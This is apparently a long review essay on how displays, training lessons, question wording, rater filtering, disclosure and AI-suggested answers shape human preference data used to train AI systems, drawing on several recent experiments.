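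People don't always follow such a number. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper, five volunteers compared animated movements with each one's total reward displayed above it as a tiebreaker. In some comparisons most of them chose the movement with the lower total, since a high-scoring movement can still look clumsy. People probably followed the van's score more closely because scoring was the point of the game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues regard their display as a proof of concept, because calculating the numbers requires the true rewards, which a developer doesn't have. Displaying a machine's estimate instead would create other problems.

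The second experiment gave groups of ten people lessons instead of numbers. One group learned to calculate the "score so far", which is partial return. They worked it out for three paths, then practised choosing by it and were told whether their choices were correct. They were also warned against choosing a path because the van might score more later. Another group learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which ranks two paths from the same start exactly as regret does. Everyone then compared 50 pairs of paths without feedback.

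The groups also answered different questions. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the trained groups answered "which path has the highest score so far?" or "which path has the highest biggest possible final score", neither of which is about preference. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of a question that names the taught measure.

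In the third experiment, the researchers gave new groups of ten the same lessons, then moved them to a different game in which a spaceship travels to Earth, with different rewards. This is closer to practice, since a developer could train raters on a toy problem before giving them real work. The partial return lesson carried over well, but the regret lesson had no detectable effect. The researchers suspect fatigue. The regret group rated the difficulty of focusing at 2.4 on average, on a scale where 7 meant very difficult, and the partial return group rated it at 1.2. The difference is significant, but 2.4 is still close to the easy end. The regret lesson also had little room to improve people's choices, because untrained people's choices already matched regret 73% of the time.

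The last two experiments changed only the question. The researchers proposed wordings and voted on them. With nine people in each group, they compared three questions:

- "Which path do you prefer?" (the control)
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (partial return)
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (regret)

The partial return question had a small but significant effect, and the regret question had none that they could detect.

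They then added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that a good decision could end badly. Groups of ten answered the control question or one of two others. The decision-making question was meant to move people towards the regret model, and "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to encourage them to judge by change in expected return. Neither moved people significantly towards its target. But the choices of people who answered the "start with" question fitted the regret model significantly better than the control group's did.

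The table gives the share of choices that matched each target model, meaning the person chose the path the model ranks higher. The significance column refers to the researchers' main test, which measures how probable the choices were under the model.

| Intervention | Target model | Match in control group | Match after intervention | Significant? | Better learned rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
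| Display | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes | Yes |
| Display | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes | Yes |
| Lesson, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes | No, worse |
| Lesson, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes | Yes |
| Lesson, new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes | Yes |
| Lesson, new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | No | Yes |
| Question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes | Yes |
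| Question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | No | Yes |
| Question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | No | Yes |
| Question, with tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | No | Mixed |

The last column shows how often the learned rewards led to nearly optimal driving. The researchers fitted reward functions to batches of choices, worked out how a van would drive under each one, and scored that driving by the rewards they had taught. They compared the groups by eye, without a statistical test. In some rows the learned rewards improved although the choices had not moved towards the target, so either something other than conformity helped or the differences are partly noise.

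The partial return lesson had the opposite result. People answered as the algorithm assumed, but the algorithm learned worse rewards from them than from the control group. This was partly because of the paths people compared. Adding 2 points to the reward for every move raises the totals of two three-move paths by 6 each and leaves the difference between them unchanged, so comparing such paths can't show whether a move loses a point or earns one. This matters because a van that earns a point for every move does best by never arriving. Learning improved for all the groups when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one path reached the goal early.

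The groups were small, and the tests treated each choice as a separate observation although each person made about 50 of them. A few unusual people could therefore have a large effect on the results. The researchers also excluded many subjects after they had made their choices, mostly for misunderstanding the game. In the experiment with lessons, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the partial return group and only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the people who remained may have differed in more than their training. They excluded 33 of 60 in the first experiment on questions, and lost the record of how many they had excluded from the display experiment. The large effects of the displays and the partial return lesson are still fairly convincing, but the results for questions are only suggestive.

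### Whether the wants stayed the same

In these experiments, the researchers defined what people wanted by assigning points in a game, and no display, lesson or question changed what a coin was worth. A survey after the comparisons checked that people understood the rules. If the rules and people's understanding of them stayed the same while the answers changed, the change must have come from how people turned rewards into answers, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues maintain. This is good evidence about scores people have just learned, but weaker evidence about wants they already had. The researchers also paid subjects for finishing the study, regardless of how well the van did.

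One possible objection is that the interventions simply taught people the rewards more thoroughly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that better understanding would have made people's choices fit both models better, whereas the partial return lesson made them fit the regret model worse than the control group's choices did. This is a strong reply for the lessons, but it doesn't work for the tunnels. There the "start with" question produced the choices that best fitted both models, as the researchers would expect from better understanding. The question couldn't have taught anyone the value of a coin, but it may have made people think harder about where the van would end up.

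A survey question in the paper's appendix gives more direct evidence. After the comparisons, the researchers reminded the trained groups of what they had been taught and asked how often they agreed with it, from 1 for "always disagreed" to 7 for "always agreed". The regret group averaged 6.3. The partial return group averaged 4.2, although three-quarters of its choices had followed the rule. Their reports had moved further than their opinions, as one would expect if the lesson changed only what they expressed. The regret group's high score is harder to interpret because nobody had asked them beforehand whether they agreed. The lesson may have persuaded them, or they may have agreed all along.

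The "biggest possible final score" assumes that the van will drive perfectly from then on, and someone who doubts this might sensibly prefer the path that has already collected two coins. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that raters' beliefs about what a system can do play a key part in their preferences. Teaching people to judge by regret may change their answers by getting them to set such doubts aside, without affecting what they want or correcting what they believe.

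Outside the laboratory, nobody has a list of true rewards to check against. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) explains why observing people's choices can't replace such a list. Behaviour results from both a reward function and a "planner", which is whatever turns a person's wants into actions, including their biases. The paper proves that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. For example, someone who chooses path L may want the van to arrive but count only the points so far, or may care about coins and not about arriving.

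Neither more observations nor a preference for the simplest explanation can separate what a person wants from how they act on it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that for any reasonable account of a person, there is another of about the same complexity in which the person wants exactly the opposite and systematically acts against those wants. So if raters' choices change after a lesson, the choices alone can't show whether the lesson changed what the raters want or how they act on it. Telling the two apart requires an assumption about people that observation doesn't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann think people do share such assumptions, since people often agree about when someone is being irrational.

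With some assumptions of this kind, a developer could run several checks. The developer could ask people "Which do you prefer?" again some weeks after the lesson. If the lesson changed only how they answer a special question, their answers to this one should be the same as before. The developer could also train one group in partial return and another in regret, interpret each group's choices with its own model and see whether the inferred rewards agree. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting answers under several models, though their purpose is to gain more information. Comparing the groups would catch a lesson that changed what one group wanted, but not a change that both groups shared. A third check is to let people live with the finished system and see whether they keep using it. None of these checks is conclusive, because each treats some other answer or action as a better guide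 to what the person wants.

### Five questions for each intervention

The display does well on most of the tests. People could see the numbers but not why they were there. Through an error, the researchers also never showed these subjects the consent form. They reported this to their ethics board, which approved the use of the data. People could ignore the numbers without effort, and about a quarter of the choices didn't match the target model. A developer could also remove the numbers and ask again before training on the answers. The numbers were true and relevant, so they gave people something to reason with, but each group saw only the measure the researchers wanted it to use. Someone who sees the score without the opportunity cost has a reason to choose L but isn't reminded of the reason to choose R. The display served interests besides the researchers' only if the van ended up driving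 better, which it generally did here.

The two lessons should be judged separately. Both groups knew the rule they were applying, although the researchers don't describe telling them that it was meant to suit an algorithm. The regret lesson gave people a more exact way to pursue a goal they already had, and they agreed with it. The partial return lesson taught people that "the better path is always the one with the higher SCORE SO FAR". This is often false under the rules of the game, because L has the higher score so far and leads to a worse delivery. During practice, the feedback could mark subjects wrong for choosing the path that would have led to the better delivery. Subjects could still click on either path, but a paid worker who has just been corrected has good reason to comply. A short lesson about a van probably has no lasting effect, though nobody followed up with the subjects.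 The partial return lesson also didn't benefit anyone, since people set their own judgment aside and the algorithm learned worse rewards.

The researchers could easily have fixed this fault by saying, "Mark the path with the higher score so far, even when you think the other path is better." This would probably have produced much the same data without saying anything untrue.

When raters carry a lesson into a new task, they know as much about the rule as before and are as free to depart from it. But those who find the rule hard to apply may fall back on another way of judging without noticing. People trained in regret rated their own ability to calculate it at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for those trained in partial return. The partial return lesson still worked in the second game, although the question there named the rule again. This persistence is useful to a developer, but it also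 makes a bad lesson harder to undo. Real work may have no correct answers that would expose the mistake before it affects thousands of ratings, and raters and users would suffer the consequences of a lesson chosen to suit the algorithm.

Changing the question raises the fewest objections. Subjects could read the wording, though they didn't know that the researchers had chosen it to influence their answers or that other people had received a different one. They had little to resist, because a person who says that L has better immediate outcomes has answered truthfully. The person is asked about a relevant consideration and can still decide how much it matters, and the developer can ask a different question later. This works for both of them if the developer records what the person was asked, but not if the developer records the answer as "prefers L". In the experiment with the tunnels, the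 researchers could see that their wording had moved people in an unplanned direction only because the rewards were known. A developer should therefore try a new wording on a task with known rewards first, especially as wording also affects people's judgments of chatbot answers.

### How this differs from filling in a form

Many people think of their income as what arrives in the bank, so an instruction on a tax form to enter income before tax changes what they report. It doesn't change what they earned, and it misleads nobody, because the taxpayer and the tax office both know what the box means. The interventions on the van can be defended in the same way when the developer interprets partial return answers with the partial return formula, because the developer and the people answering then give the answers the same meaning. The defence fails if someone later publishes the data as a record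 of what people prefer.

Ordinary instructions to raters work this way. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) told raters scoring helpfulness to "focus solely" on the quality, clarity and completeness of the information and to leave safety out. A rater following that instruction can give a dangerous answer three points out of three without endorsing it. A developer who trained a chatbot on those scores alone, as though they measured overall approval, would be misreading them.

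Such a code can leave people no way to report something they care about, even when the instruction is honest. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had people compare ways for a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee. Before some comparisons, a message named the feature the robot was uncertain about, such as the distance to a person, and the algorithm interpreted the answers as though nothing else had mattered. Among 12 participants, the message significantly improved the learned rewards and made the questions easier to answer. Unlike the lessons about the van, it was also open about its purpose. But one participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another had "liked balancing" the features without help. In simulations where the robot was uncertain about only one feature, the benefit of such messages faded as the questions went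 on, because the answers held no information about how to trade that feature against the rest.

How much a developer may teach raters depends on why it wants their ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes rating as extension, as evidence and as authority. If raters extend the designers' own judgment, teaching them the designers' standard is ordinary job training. If their answers are evidence of what people think, teaching them can distort that evidence unless the developer can correct for the effect. If raters have the authority to decide how a system should behave, telling them which path is "always" better takes that decision away from them.

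Companies rarely make clear which of these they intend. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, point out that developers tell raters in advance how to interpret "good" behaviour, then filter out or merge the raters' disagreements. They studied OpenAI's public documents since 2017 and concluded that current disclosure is too limited for outsiders to evaluate the results properly. Booth also worked on the van experiments, for which the team released the data, the interfaces and videos of what subjects saw, so anyone who uses the data can find out that "better" meant "higher score so far" for one group of ten people.

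## Questions that help to create the preference they measure

The people who judged the van's paths had at least learned what a coin was worth. A rater asked whether a chatbot's reply is too blunt may never have considered how blunt a chatbot should be, but will still click on one of the options. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many such clicks don't record a preference, and that developers should find out which ones do before working out how to combine them.

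### Four kinds of answer

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their later answers on several issues bore little relation to their first answers. This suggested that many of them had no opinion and had answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. They are common enough that adding an "I don't know" option can greatly change a survey's results.

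Other people care about a question but have no answer ready. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that people may choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down. If both answers came from a fixed ranking, they would agree. Ten years later, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people choose differently between the same options when the description changes, as a patient might when told a survival rate instead of the matching death rate. Slovic later argued that people often construct their preferences while answering, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time.

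Ghafouri and colleagues add two more categories and suggest how developers should handle each. The scores in the table's examples are one person's repeated ratings of the same chatbot reply, on a scale that runs to 100.

| Kind of answer | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-attitude:** the person has no preference and answers because the form requires it | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude the answer or give it less weight |
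| **Constructed preference:** the person puts one together while answering | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Ask a better question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| **Measurement artifact:** the answer reflects a fault in the process, such as a misread task | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | Fix the form or screen the raters |
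| **Genuine preference:** the answer reflects the person's values or tastes, even if these are still unsettled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 | Train on it, and preserve disagreement between people |

To sort answers into these categories, a developer has to ask more than once. A preference should stay the same when irrelevant details change, so the developer can repeat a question in a later session, reword it, swap the order of the replies, or ask about several items that involve the same value. Answers that change over time suggest a non-attitude, answers that change with the wording suggest a constructed preference, and answers that change with the order suggest that the rater settled for the first acceptable reply. These checks don't detect a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", because that rater's answers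 are consistent.

In a simple version of the underlying model, people with a preference give the same answer both times, and people without one pick at random between two options, so they match their earlier answer half the time. Under this model, a rater whose repeated choices agree 80% of the time must have a preference on 60% of the items, since 60% plus half of the remaining 40% is 80%. But a rater with a mild preference on every item, who picks the favoured option 89% of the time, would also agree with their earlier choices about 80% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such mild preferences can be worth training on. Asking each question only twice can't distinguish the two raters, so the researchers also judge whether anyone could plausibly care about the content, and much depends on that judgment.

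Repeating some items is a cheap basic check. In one example, repeating 5% of them adds $250 to a $5,000 job, although each rater needs at least 15 to 20 repeats for a reliable estimate.

### What the checks found

The researchers tried their checks on two public datasets. One of them, PRISM, records people's conversations with 21 chatbot models in late 2023 and their ratings of the replies. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person, 136 (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers examined the 44 cases in which the prompt, reply and model were all the same, and classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference.

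These are shares of the inconsistent answers, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. They also depend on the coding rule, which counted all 18 inconsistencies about greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes because the researchers could think of no preference someone might have about them. These inconsistencies may have other explanations. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) explains that PRISM participants rated up to four models' replies to the same opening message. "Hi there!" might get 100 next to a broken reply and 50 next to three equally good ones. A score of 50, which appears in several of the published examples, could also be the closest the scale allowed to "no opinion".

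Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the 20%. The higher figure appears to come from a pool of about 44,000 pairs with similar prompts. If so, many of those pairs would be one person's scores for different models' replies to the same prompt, and a consistent person could give a good reply 80 and a bad one 30.

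In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. The researchers picked out seven pairs of similar requests and judged that three made the same request in different words. On those three pairs, 17% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

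One of these pairs asked how to find weaknesses in an app by taking it apart. More than a fifth of people changed their rating by over 30 points between the two versions, but some went up and others went down, and the averages were 48 and 49. For the reactor pair, the average fell from 80 to 65. Collecting more ratings will cancel out the swings in the first case but not the shift in the second, where the wording moved people in the same direction. A chatbot trained on such ratings could learn to treat one phrasing of a dangerous request more leniently than the other.

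One researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some of those decisions are debatable. One version of the question about the app says that the weaknesses are not to be exploited, while the other asks for "detailed steps". A careful rater might think the second is more harmful, and would then have a reason to treat the two differently.

### Who a filter removes

A developer could discard the raters who seem least consistent. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, doing this in PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests and moved mean ratings by about 13 points. These figures don't come from repeated or reworded questions. The researchers had three AI models sort the requests into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and for each person and theme they calculated

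inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected if the same number of ratings were drawn at random from all of that person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within the theme as they do in general. Suppose a theme contains five requests that run from mild to serious. One rater gives them 85, 90, 90, 90 and 95, which have a variance of 10. Another gives them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, which have a variance of 800. If random draws from either person's ratings have a variance of 1,000, the ratios are 0.01 and 0.8. By this measure the second rater is much less consistent, but they may have noticed that some requests are more serious than others, and they might give the same scores next month.

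The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. If the halves are the same size, the average for everyone lies midway between them, so discarding the less consistent half would raise it by about 6.6 points. To get the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took the majority view. Compared with draws from all the raters, 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The paper doesn't show how these numbers yield 18.6%. Some close verdicts would probably change with any half of the raters, so a randomly chosen half would be a useful comparison.

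Even so, this filter would change whose standards the data reflect. People with higher inconsistency ratios tended to rate requests as less harmful (a correlation of −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments bias the data towards permissiveness. But strict raters' scores for harmful requests may bunch near the top of the scale, which would lower their ratios, while permissive raters may draw more distinctions. In that case, the filter would remove permissive raters' views, either along with the noise or instead of it.

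Age, sex, politics, religion and other traits barely predicted a person's ratio, so the filter doesn't obviously exclude a particular social group. The ratios varied smoothly from person to person and were mostly below 1, so a cut at the median would discard many people whose ratings were far from random, not just a few bad raters.

A person can also give inconsistent scores while having stable priorities. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of their overall scores was 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. A person's score on the ten-point scale would have had to move by about 4.4 points before one could be confident that their view had changed. Yet the weight the group gave to originality, feasibility and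 other criteria stayed much the same. A filter that removed people with inconsistent scores could have discarded some who knew what they valued but weren't sure how to turn it into a number.

Sometimes there is too little data to tell whether people have stable preferences. Chen and colleagues randomly split each PRISM participant's conversations in half and used each half to estimate how strongly that person rewarded features such as length. The two estimates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. But the correlations were about as low when the researchers simulated people whose tastes differed in stable ways, by as much as the full data suggested. The typical participant had only six conversations, too few to reveal a stable taste.

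It therefore seems safer to discard particular answers than to exclude particular people. A developer loses little by leaving out ratings of greetings, and can rewrite a request that confuses everyone. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest giving doubtful answers less weight and adding an "unsure" button, but leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

They advise developers to keep raters from noticing the repeated items. Raters who recognize an item can repeat their earlier answer from memory, and those who fear losing work have a reason to do so. They would then look consistent without having firmer preferences. Developers can still be fairly open about this by telling raters that some items will reappear, but not which ones.

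### When the form of the question matters less

Other recent studies found smaller or different effects. Before their conversations, PRISM participants rated how important it was to them that an AI have qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity, which were listed in a random order for each person. Chen and colleagues found that an item's position moved its rating by at most 1.4 points out of 100, with no significant effect overall. This suggests that the order of survey items matters little, but the analysis didn't cover their wording or the order in which raters see chatbot replies. The average ratings for factuality and helpfulness were close to 90, which left little room for them to rise.

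It made more difference whether the researchers used people's statements about replies in general or their ratings of particular replies. Chen and colleagues chose a feature of the text to represent each quality in the survey, such as the density of numbers and names for factuality. On average, people who said a quality mattered to them didn't reward the matching feature more than others did, but they did give higher ratings to models that other participants had perceived as strong on that quality. People who had asked for shorter replies in earlier conversations later gave less credit for length, but their relative priorities in the survey had not predicted this. In a consistency check, the survey and the ratings might therefore seem to contradict each other when they had measured different things.

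*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of collecting feedback. The 360 participants, whom the researchers had recruited for a paper written in 2022, guided software that summarised news articles or adjusted the colours of photographs. Some rated one result at a time on a slider, some chose between two, and others rated or ranked several at once. With every interface, at least one measure of quality improved. People who rated one result at a time needed more rounds, but the differences between choosing from a pair and judging a list were mostly subtle. Because the researchers paired interfaces with different learning algorithms, some of the differences may be due to the algorithms.

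The interface did affect how people expressed uncertainty. People who ranked summaries on a form that didn't allow ties ticked "I don't know" significantly more often than people whose form allowed them. Some of them presumably ticked it because they thought two summaries were equally good. If the form had offered neither option, they would have had to invent an order, and the software would have learned from it.

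### What a manipulative question distorts

Jacob knew what he wanted in the cafeteria, but when a person has no preference until someone asks, it is hard to say what a loaded question changes. If every wording helps to create the preference, critics need a standard other than comparison with a neutral question to call one wording manipulative.

Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot should tell users that their business plans are weak. It asks raters, most of whom have never thought about the question. Of these raters, 80% say yes when asked whether the chatbot should "be honest about a plan's flaws", but only 35% say yes when asked whether it should "discourage people from starting a business".

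One possible standard is the answer that people give under every equivalent wording. The consistency checks use this standard, and it works well for detecting problems. A gap of 45 points shows that the company shouldn't rely on either number, but it doesn't show which wording is at fault. The midpoint, 57.5%, isn't an answer to any question that the company asked. Someone also has to decide whether the wordings are equivalent, and here they aren't quite, because a chatbot can point out flaws without discouraging anyone. Consistency also doesn't rule out manipulation, since the user with the hidden error message would pass this test.

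Another standard is what people would say if they had the relevant facts and enough time to reflect. The company could show raters several plans, describe what happened to the people behind them and let the raters discuss the cases. Many might conclude that the chatbot should mention serious flaws if the user asks for an opinion, which neither question allowed them to say. People still construct their preferences under this standard, but they are expected to do it carefully.

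But someone has to choose the cases, and raters who start with the case of a founder who went bankrupt may reach a different view from those who start with one who nearly gave up a plan that would have worked. If groups with different starting points reach the same view, that is good evidence for it, but otherwise there may be no single view for reflection to reveal. Reflection can also be the wrong standard. A rater's first reaction is probably better evidence of whether a joke is funny.

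A third standard is whether people still accept the question, and the use of their answers, after learning how the company designed it. Few people would mind learning that the company tried six wordings and kept this one because test raters misread the others. If it had kept the wording that produced the most support for a policy it had already chosen, many would want to withdraw their answers, including some who support the policy. They would object that the company had used them to produce a result, which can be true even if the result matches what they think.

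Whether people accept an influence once it is disclosed to them seems the best of the three standards for identifying manipulation, because it doesn't require anyone to know their true preference. But paid raters may be reluctant to object. Their acceptance also means little if the influence has changed what they want, or if they haven't understood the disclosure, as many people hadn't in several of the experiments that Michaelsen reviewed. The other two standards are more useful for deciding what to train on. The company should hold back answers from training if they change with the wording, and reflection may produce better ones.

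On this view, a question can be manipulative even if the person had no preference beforehand, because it can distort how they form one. It does this by making the answer depend on something that the person wouldn't accept as a reason and that the company chose for its effect. A developer who picks a bad wording by accident has asked a poor question but hasn't manipulated anyone.

Non-attitudes are different because a person with no view about how a chatbot should say hello loses nothing by clicking at random. But the click is recorded as a preference that nobody has, and this false record may harm the people who later use the chatbot.

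### Telling people what their answers will train

Under the third standard, people judge a question after learning about its design and purpose, but that knowledge can change their answers. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers that seem unfair.

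Participants responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI that they would meet in a later session, and told the other 103 nothing about training. Those who thought they were training an AI rejected significantly more offers of $3 or less, but there was no significant difference for higher offers. Rejecting a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents, because the bonus was 5% of the winnings from one randomly chosen round.

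As a reminder, the informed group also saw a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI". Feeling watched might have made people stricter about fairness, and the design can't separate that effect from the effect of what they believed about the training.

In a second experiment, participants rejected more unfair offers even when only other people would meet the AI, so wanting better offers for themselves in the later session cannot be the whole explanation. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, then reversed the incentive. Some participants trained an AI to respond to offers that they would make later, so they would profit by accepting low offers and teaching the AI to do the same. They still rejected unfair offers, which the researchers interpret as a sign that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on calculation.

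Treiman and colleagues conclude that behaviour during training may not match people's baseline preferences. That is true if the baseline is how people behave when they think only the money is at stake, but a person who learns that an AI will copy their choices has a new reason to consider. Someone might accept $2 for themselves and still not want an AI to make such offers to everyone. A developer who wants to predict what people will accept in a private bargain should use the answers of those who didn't know about the training. The informed answers may be a better guide to how an AI should treat people, although people who know they have some power over the result may use it.

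Disclosure may also affect people's choices after the training ends. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five studies in which people again changed their choices to teach an AI fairness. The researchers later invited participants to play again and told them that their choices would not train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept choosing as though they still were, which the researchers attribute to habit.

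## Showing raters the machine's own guess

When raters can't tell which answer is better, the developer can often show them an AI system's estimate of the right answer or of what they prefer. This can save raters effort and alert them to mistakes they would have missed. But some raters may simply accept the estimate, and the developer will then record it as their own judgment and may train the next system on it.

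### An answer that is already selected

Two films differ in many ways, so a choice between them doesn't show which difference mattered. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tried to find out by showing people the system's interpretation of each choice. They had a language model list ten dimensions for films, such as humour and emotional depth, and ten for everyday moral dilemmas, such as privacy and social harmony. In one experiment, 449 people made 20 choices between films, and in another, 450 made 20 choices between ways of handling a dilemma.

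The researchers randomly divided the people in each experiment into three groups. One group only made choices. The other two groups made each choice and then saw three statements about themselves, such as "You love action intensity". People in the "affirm" group could keep or remove each statement. People in the "categories" group saw a five-level scale with the system's level already selected, and could change that level. For films, the scale ran from "skip" to "love".

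The program based the statements entirely on the choice the person had just made. It compared the chosen film with the rejected one, picked the three dimensions on which they differed most, and turned the size of each difference into a level. Someone who picked an action film because a favourite actor was in it might read that they loved action.

A preselected level is a default, the standard example of a nudge. People may leave a default alone because it is right, it seems close enough, they take it as a recommendation or they haven't read it. The developer's records look the same in each case. People had already made the choice that the default described, so the default couldn't affect that choice.

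The researchers measured accuracy by fitting a model to all but one of a person's choices and predicting the missing one. For the choice-only groups, the table compares a model that used the ten named dimensions with one that used ten random ones. For the other groups, it compares two models that used the named dimensions, one with people's responses to the statements and one without. People in these groups also compared two summaries of their own preferences, one from each model, on a six-point scale. A positive average means they preferred the summary from the model that used their responses.

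| Group | Accuracy gain, dilemmas | Accuracy gain, films | Summary preference, dilemmas | Summary preference, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice only | +8.1 points | +6.8 points | – | – |
| Affirm | +4.5 points | −0.7 points | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Categories | +2.3 points | +2.6 points | +0.64 | +1.37 |

Every figure except the −0.7 is statistically significant. But the accuracy gains use settings that the researchers chose after the experiment by testing them on separate groups of participants. With the settings that produced the summaries people read, the responses improved accuracy on dilemmas by 1.8 points in the affirm group and 1.1 in the categories group. On films, the gains were 0.1 and 0.5. Of these four gains, only the 1.8 was significant. People who chose films therefore clearly preferred summaries that predicted their choices hardly any better. The summaries may have described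 them better in some way that 20 choices couldn't reveal, or people may have liked the summaries for repeating statements they had just accepted.

A gain in accuracy doesn't prove that people told the system anything new. If someone accepts every statement, the system could have calculated their responses from their choices, so it counts the same choices twice. This might still improve predictions when there are few choices to learn from, which is when the responses helped most. The paper doesn't report how often people changed a level. Both groups started from the system's statements, so the experiments can't show how people would have described themselves without seeing those statements first.

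The statements might also influence later choices. Someone who has just agreed that they love action films might pick the next one to be consistent, and the system's prediction would then come true partly because of the statement. Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested a similar possibility with random statements attributed to an AI. People decided whether a kidney should go to a patient with a longer life expectancy or one with more dependent children. In the first study, 91 people made ten decisions, read that they cared a lot about one of these factors, and then made ten more. The statement had no detectable effect.

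In the second study, people read the statement before making any decisions. Those told that they cared more about life expectancy favoured it 56% of the time, compared with 45% of the time for those who read no statement, a difference just short of significance. A statement about dependants had no detectable effect. In a third study, the AI's statement about life expectancy again had no significant effect, but the same statement from "expert psychologists" raised how often people favoured life expectancy from 40% to 60%. Deciding first may therefore protect people from such influence, but the evidence is weak, partly because the first study also used simpler decisions.

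### Correcting the machine's figures

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a task with correct answers, unlike the question of whether someone choosing a film loves action, which only that person can answer. They showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table, they gave a figure for one year and type of emission, "according to the AI", and asked, "Is this correct?" The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made in earlier work.

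Everyone saw the same ten tables. The researchers randomly varied whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, whether people who rejected a figure had to type the correct one, and whether the most accurate 10% would earn a 75 pence bonus. They scored answers on the last seven tables, four of which came with wrong figures. People could undercorrect by accepting a wrong figure or overcorrect by rejecting a correct one.

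People who had to type a correction undercorrected more and overcorrected less. These effects roughly cancelled out, and 68% of their answers were right, compared with 66% for people who only had to click. The bonus made no clear difference.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. At least a week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views overcorrected more than those with more favourable views, but they undercorrected less and were more accurate overall. Participants who hadn't taken the survey also undercorrected more than the group with less favourable views, and they are probably closer to the people a developer would normally hire. Participants aged 35 and over undercorrected less than younger ones, and men overcorrected less than women.

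The accuracy of the first three figures had no detectable effect on how people treated the rest. Beck and colleagues suggest that people either judged each figure afresh or already had firm beliefs about AI. Some may also have missed the early mistakes and so learned nothing from them. Participants caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke a rule about which emissions count. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it can't show how many of these mistakes people would have made on their own.

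### Wrong suggestions to experts

Bad suggestions can mislead experts too. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Radiology*, 2023), examined automation bias, the tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems. Wrong AI suggestions "roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy" in that study, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, by Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026). The later paper discusses AI judges, which grade the work of other medical AI systems, and recommends that people who audit a judge shouldn't see its verdicts.

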